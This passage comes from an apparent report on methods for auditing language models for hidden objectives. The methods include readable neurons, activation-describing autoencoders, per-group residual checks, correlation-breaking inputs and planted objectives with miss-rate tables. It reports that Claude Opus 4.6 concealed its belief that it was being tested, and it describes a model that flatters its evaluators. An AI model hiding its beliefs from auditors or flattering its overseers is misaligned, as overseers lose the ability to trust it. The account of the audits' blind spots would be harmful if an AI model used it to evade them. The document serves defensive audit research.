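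Cammarata is more hopeful, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. In an image model with an improved architecture, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis. If it holds, an auditor could study the network directly instead of relying on an autoencoder that leaves something out, but would still have to work out which combination of readable neurons amounts to an objective.

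Lindsey thinks translating activations into text is more tractable than a complete account. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases where Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so. On an automated auditing benchmark, agents with the tool outperformed the baselines, sometimes without access to the training data.

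The describing model isn't restricted to a fixed list, so it could name an objective that no auditor has considered. But its training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, whether or not they are true. The two models could in principle use ordinary words to carry information beyond the words' usual meanings, which would be a new form of leakage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with independent methods. Lindsey considers such tools not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

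### Checks that don't require naming the objective

An auditor can report the unexplained part of a model's behaviour separately for different groups of inputs, since an average can hide rare behaviour. For the model that flatters Anthropic researchers, the auditor could submit the same essay with many different stated employers and compare how well the explanation predicts the feedback. Some groups will have a larger unexplained part because their texts are harder to explain, as the work on autoencoders suggests. It is fairer to compare the model with an earlier version on the same texts, and to investigate if the unexplained part grew for only one group during training. This check fails if nobody tests the relevant group, or if a named concept is such a good proxy for the objective that little remains unexplained.

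An auditor can also fit the same explanation to several collections of inputs, preferably from very different sources. If a weight varies widely between collections, as the politeness weight did for the response scorer, that suggests a concept is missing, even if the auditor has no idea which one. It could also mean that the true relationship is curved or that concepts interact. Stable weights are weaker evidence that nothing is missing, because an omitted concept may be correlated with one in the vocabulary to the same degree in every collection the auditor has.

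If the auditor suspects a particular correlation, inputs that break it are much more informative. A surrogate with a weight of 0.8 on politeness predicts a score of 0.8 for a response one unit more polite than average and −0.8 for one that is one unit less polite. If the polite response is also one unit shorter than average and the impolite one is one unit longer, the scorer gives them −0.8 and 0.8.

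An auditor who doesn't suspect a particular objective can ask a chatbot for many responses to each question and read the one the scorer rates highest. These responses will tend to be long, and the auditor may notice this without having thought of length beforehand. Lamparth and colleagues recommend this kind of selection, or a short period of training, with at least two different starting models. Selection is less useful for an objective that appears only in unusual circumstances, because the questions may never trigger it.

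A search without a fixed list can consider more possibilities, whether the searcher looks for biases in a judge or reads descriptions of activations, but its results depend on what the searcher can recognise. Several searchers with different tools should miss less than one who repeats the same method, provided their blind spots differ. Someone also has to test each suggestion on new inputs, since an open search produces false leads. In AuditBench, models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and agents wasted effort on these false confessions.

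Planting objectives is the only one of these checks that gives an estimate of how often an audit misses something. The team that plants them should keep them secret from the auditors and choose some that the vocabulary has no word for, as Abid and colleagues did when they deleted the true cause from their bank of concepts. If the auditors find every planted objective, the number of objectives still limits what they can conclude:

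| Planted objectives, all found | Highest miss rate compatible with this (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |

These limits are based on the assumption that the real objective resembles the planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their planted objectives may be unusually easy to find, because narrow training on a single behaviour leaves clear traces in a model, while an objective that emerges during ordinary training could be more diffuse. Somebody also has to think of an objective in order to plant it, so a planted objective can't be one that nobody anticipated, even if it is new to the auditors and missing from their vocabulary.
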